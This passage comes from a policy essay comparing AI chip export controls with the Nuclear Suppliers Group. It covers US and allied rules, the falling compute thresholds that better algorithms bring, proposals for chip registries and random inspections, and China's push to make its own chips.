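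Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan. A standing group might have shortened the delay by agreeing on a common start date, though each parliament and ministry would still have needed time to act.

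The arrangement has the core of a supplier regime, but it lacks a public common list, and its parties have announced no system of refusal notices. It mainly covers chipmaking machines. To control the AI chips themselves, the United States relies largely on its own law, including the "foreign direct product rule", under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Taiwan publicly agreed to support enforcement of that rule.

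### What allies' laws permit

Allied governments could do more than they have. Allen and Goldston compared the export control laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with American law. They found that allies can generally put advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on national control lists even when no international regime lists them. Missing legal powers therefore cannot fully explain the slow Dutch and Japanese response. Political will, American diplomacy and the capacity to enforce controls also matter.

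Outside control lists, allies have much narrower powers than the United States. The United States can require licences for sales to named companies through its Entity List. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more limited versions, while the European Union has to use sanctions law. American rules also restrict ordinary goods going to an advanced Chinese chip factory, and Americans need a licence to help run one. Allies mostly reserve such controls for weapons of mass destruction or military uses, although South Korea and Taiwan restrict some help to Chinese chipmakers through other laws. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

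In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally avoided the requirement by moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea. A common list would not prevent this if members' laws applied only within their own borders.

The United States has also used its wider powers to pressure allies. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign equipment containing any chip of American origin, a category defined so broadly that it covers practically every chip. American restrictions applied to South Korean equipment and high-speed memory even when sold from South Korea, though the country might be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls. Such pressure can produce matching rules, but a government that adopts them under threat has not had the say over the control list that an NSG member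 has.

### The diffusion rule and Pax Silica

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers and would also have controlled some model weights. American companies objected, as did partner and allied governments, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule had the worldwide reach of a supplier regime, but the United States wrote it alone, and other chip-producing countries had no vote on the tiers, including their own placement.

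Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is closer to a coalition. It is a declaration on securing AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first signatories, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. The declaration is non-binding, so it does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale. The NSG's guidelines are non-binding too, but they give licensing officers specific rules to apply. Pax Silica's signatories also include both suppliers and large buyers of chips, which may help with investment but makes them unlikely to agree there on whom to refuse.

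### The rule of November 2026

The latest major step, again American, is a rule on computing power rented from abroad, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been using them remotely, through data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau.

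The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading the chips over several sites. A data centre that begins serving such customers after receiving the chips needs a licence at that point. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

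A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau may also impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

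Like the NSG's limits on resale, the US rule on remote access controls what happens after delivery, but it is otherwise unilateral. The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Its exemption for American companies also gives it a commercial slant. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier system in Singapore, where local and other foreign operators would need licences but Amazon, Microsoft and Google would not.

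Singapore responded cautiously and did not promise matching controls. Its ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access". The government said in a statement that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

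In 2022, Shivakumar and colleagues wanted Singapore in a coalition of chip producers. Singapore has since signed Pax Silica, but Washington now treats it as a place from which chips may be diverted. The two governments are investigating some of the same companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-east Asia. Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators gave it little help despite repeated requests. The NSG's members have a regular channel for telling each other about suspicious buyers, and Washington could offer Singapore something similar without waiting for a full regime.

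## Are AI chips enough like nuclear goods for such controls to work?

Even if the main chip-producing countries agreed on a common list and told each other which exports they had refused, they would be controlling goods that differ from uranium and centrifuges in important ways. Sastry and colleagues admit several of these differences in the same appendix that compares training a model with enriching uranium, and critics have added others. Some matter less than they first appear to. The most serious is that developers need less and less compute to reach any given level of AI capability.

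### No radiation to detect

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, which helps border officers find them and lets inspectors check a state's declarations against measurements. Sastry and colleagues accept that chips are harder to detect at ports because they are not radioactive, and that inspectors could not monitor them with the technical methods used for uranium.

Many chips could be smuggled, but the number is hard to estimate. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) roughly estimated that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China illegally that year. It suggested that a determined effort could obtain thousands to tens of thousands a year. Its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, with the top of the range equal to about 4 per cent of its forecast for world AI chip production in 2025.

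AI chips' lack of radiation is a bigger problem for inspections like the IAEA's than for export controls like the NSG's. Machine tools and the inverters that Pakistan bought in the 1970s are not radioactive either, and suppliers control them with licences, questions about end use and shared intelligence. Large clusters are also conspicuous. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on building verification into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect intelligence agencies to search satellite images for unexplained buildings and to notice when a country's AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour. These methods might reveal a cluster of 40,000 chips, but probably not one of a few hundred.

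### A trained model can be copied

A state that obtains a bomb design still needs the material and skill to build the bomb, and Sastry and colleagues cite historical research finding that design information alone is often not enough. But a person with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip training, the stage that chip controls are meant to limit, and running the model takes much less compute than training it.

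Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that "all it takes is one person to leak the model." He still thought control was possible, because the leading companies had largely stopped publishing their weights and offered their models online, where they could monitor use. Countries that accepted the rules could get easier access to very capable models for scientific work. This argument is now weaker. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released highly competitive models with downloadable weights. A group of chip exporters can refuse to sell a buyer chips, but it cannot stop that buyer from downloading one of these models.

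Aarne and Petrie expect small users to keep access to some compute through consumer graphics cards, but argue that these users would pose little threat without the weights of the most powerful models. Chip controls therefore depend on the developers' computer security. Aarne and Petrie say a thief might need to compromise only one protected chip to extract a model. Even if a model is stolen, chip controls can still limit how many copies of it a buyer can run and who trains the next one.

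### Many uses, and costlier refusals

A regulator can infer a good deal about what uranium is for from its degree of enrichment, but almost nothing about what an AI chip is for from the chip itself. The NSG officer in the earlier example could refuse a machine tool because plumbing fittings do not need such accuracy. A buyer of 10,000 AI chips, however, can truthfully name drug research, translation or advertising, and later use the same chips for something else. Refusing the sale would also block all the harmless uses.

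Officials may not agree on what they are trying to prevent, either. Nuclear suppliers had the example of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Robert Trager, a compute researcher discussed earlier, told CyberScoop that nobody knew exactly what controls AI would require because nobody knew exactly what it would do. CNAS was more specific in the same year, naming autonomous cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. A licensing officer could keep those dangers in mind, though any large cluster might contribute to them.

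Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that nuclear technology also has many uses, including in medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, and that the IAEA deals with all of them. This is true, but most of those uses do not require the enrichment plants that suppliers guard most closely. The NSG's Dual-Use List is a better comparison, because suppliers control exports of the goods on it by checking the buyer carefully.

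A chip regime could do the same if it focused on very large purchases. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that some members of an expert working group expected well-chosen thresholds to affect mainly expensive, high-end clusters, since ordinary research and business use far less compute. But the thresholds would have to keep changing.

### The falling threshold

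The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb is roughly fixed by physics, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find better algorithms.

For example, a chip that can perform 990 trillion operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, achieves perhaps 30 per cent of that during training. In 90 days it completes about 2.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 43,000 chips for 90 days. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, developers can get the same result two years later with one thirty-sixth of the compute, or about 1,200 chips for 90 days.

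The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Using three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimated how much capability rises with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. They then measured how much the best models had improved beyond what extra compute would explain. Better algorithms added 0.297 points a year, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

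That estimate is very uncertain. The central values for the three Llama families are fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The method also treats the rate as the same for small and large training runs, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
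|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end) | 43,000 | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 43,000 | 7,200 | 1,200 |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 43,000 | 870 | 17 |

At the central rate, the run would fit within about 760 H100s after roughly two years and three months. That is the size at which the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power begins to apply. The NSG's last full review of its lists took three years. In that time, a sixfold yearly gain would cut the compute required by a factor of 216.

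Evidence from a leading developer suggests that this problem already exists. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. By the same arithmetic, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 4,300 chips 90 days.

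Regulators could instead set limits on what training produces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warns that the measure leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss would be of little use to export officials in any case, because only the developer can measure it, whereas officials can count chips from sales records.

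People disagree about how much this undermines compute controls. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure referred only to "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. He guessed that even with the improvements of 2026, developers would still need about 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, a leading Anthropic model. That much computation requires a large cluster now but will not always.

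Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore argue that the owners of large clusters will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences, so regulators need only govern the frontier as it moves. This argument is good if the aim is to keep a lead, but weaker for the NSG's aim of denying a particular weapon to everyone who lacks it. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models exist, and the defences have to be ready by the time that model becomes cheap.

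Compute also affects how quickly the threshold falls, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone would speed up progress by about 37 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger than it looks. A country short of chips would find fewer improvements itself, but it could still use any that others published.

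Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that compute controls may influence when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. On that view, a government that adopts controls gains time and needs a plan for using it.

### Counting chips without an IAEA

The detailed proposal for chips that most resembles IAEA safeguards is CNAS's 2023 plan for an American registry of exported AI chips with random inspections.

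Owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks the Commerce Department would pick identifiers at random from the registry, and the owners would have to present those chips at short notice. Owners could mail the chips to one of 30 American trade offices abroad, where staff would check the identifiers, look for tampering and return the chips within a day or two. A missing chip could lead to an investigation or a temporary ban on buying more.

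The plan does not aim to find every missing chip. It aims to detect a loss big enough to supply a large AI cluster. Let S be the number of exported chips and N the smallest loss worth detecting. If N chips are missing, a random check has a chance of N/S of picking one of them. The chance that n checks all miss is (1 − N/S)<sup>n</sup>. To detect the loss with probability p, the inspectors need this number of checks:

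n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If a million chips had been exported, inspectors would need to check 229 at random to be 90 per cent confident of detecting a loss of 10,000. Doing this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. CNAS estimated that the full programme would cost about $11 million a year and could handle up to 30,000 inspections. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace far more chips than this because of faults.

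The number is low because the assumptions are generous. The registry must be complete and accurate, and the selection must be random. Inspectors must always recognise a false or altered chip, and owners must be unable to bring a diverted chip back before the deadline. CNAS also treated all chips as equally risky, although it suggested checking trusted cloud companies less often. Foreign governments would have to tolerate an American inspection scheme on their territory, and the registry would not cover chips that China makes itself.

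The task gets harder as the number of missing chips worth detecting falls. If that number fell to 1,200, as in the illustration above, and the stock of exported chips grew to 10 million, the formula would give about 19,000 inspections every six months, or 38,000 a year. That is more than the planned programme could handle. At CNAS's estimate of $200 each, the inspections would still cost less than $8 million a year, so money is a smaller obstacle than access and honest records.

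Since 2023, attention has moved from posting chips to having them report their own location. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Tang and Tran. In early 2026 it appeared to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Early demonstrations of such systems were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That can leave the country uncertain near a border, but it is accurate enough for investigators to decide where to look first.

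A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

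By then Congress was considering including the bill in the annual defence act. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods and take up to a year to impose one. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random ones. The objection is sound because CNAS's formula depends on random selection, and an audit that the owner can foresee gives much weaker evidence.

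A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. The IAEA has an easier task with uranium, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched it. As a substitute for such measurements, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes secure hardware on the chip that would let the chip's owner prove, for example, how much computation a training run used without revealing the data. Leading chips already have many of the necessary features, but companies did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that strengthening them would take 18 months to four years, and said governments would still need to track ownership and carry out some inspections.

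### Chinese chips

Sastry and colleagues warn that refusals may also push a buyer to make the goods itself. There are nuclear precedents. CyberScoop points out that China built atomic and thermonuclear bombs despite export controls.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for selling China Nvidia's H200, a chip a generation behind the company's best at the time. The change is a partial test of whether American export refusals are the main reason China is trying to replace foreign chips. If they were, relaxing one should have weakened China's efforts, but Tang and Tran found no sign that it had. According to reports they cite, Beijing approved imports selectively, made some approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran think China may use the H200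 as a stopgap until its own production grows.

This weakens the argument that controls lead countries to replace imported chips with their own, since China seems to want its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Controls may still speed up the switch. Tang and Tran note that even conditions on permitted sales, such as reporting who uses the chips, give a country another reason to prefer its own.

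Chinese production also remained limited. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the new policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026. They report that the H200 also kept an advantage over Huawei's leading chips in software, networking and performance per watt. On these figures, refusing to export H200s in early 2026 would still have deprived Chinese developers of a great deal of compute.

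Chatham House is less favourable to the controls. It accepts that they limit the compute available to Chinese companies, but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, helped by better use of memory and by synthetic data. A country with slower or fewer chips can therefore still reach a given capability, but later. The delay gets shorter as algorithms improve and Chinese factories expand.
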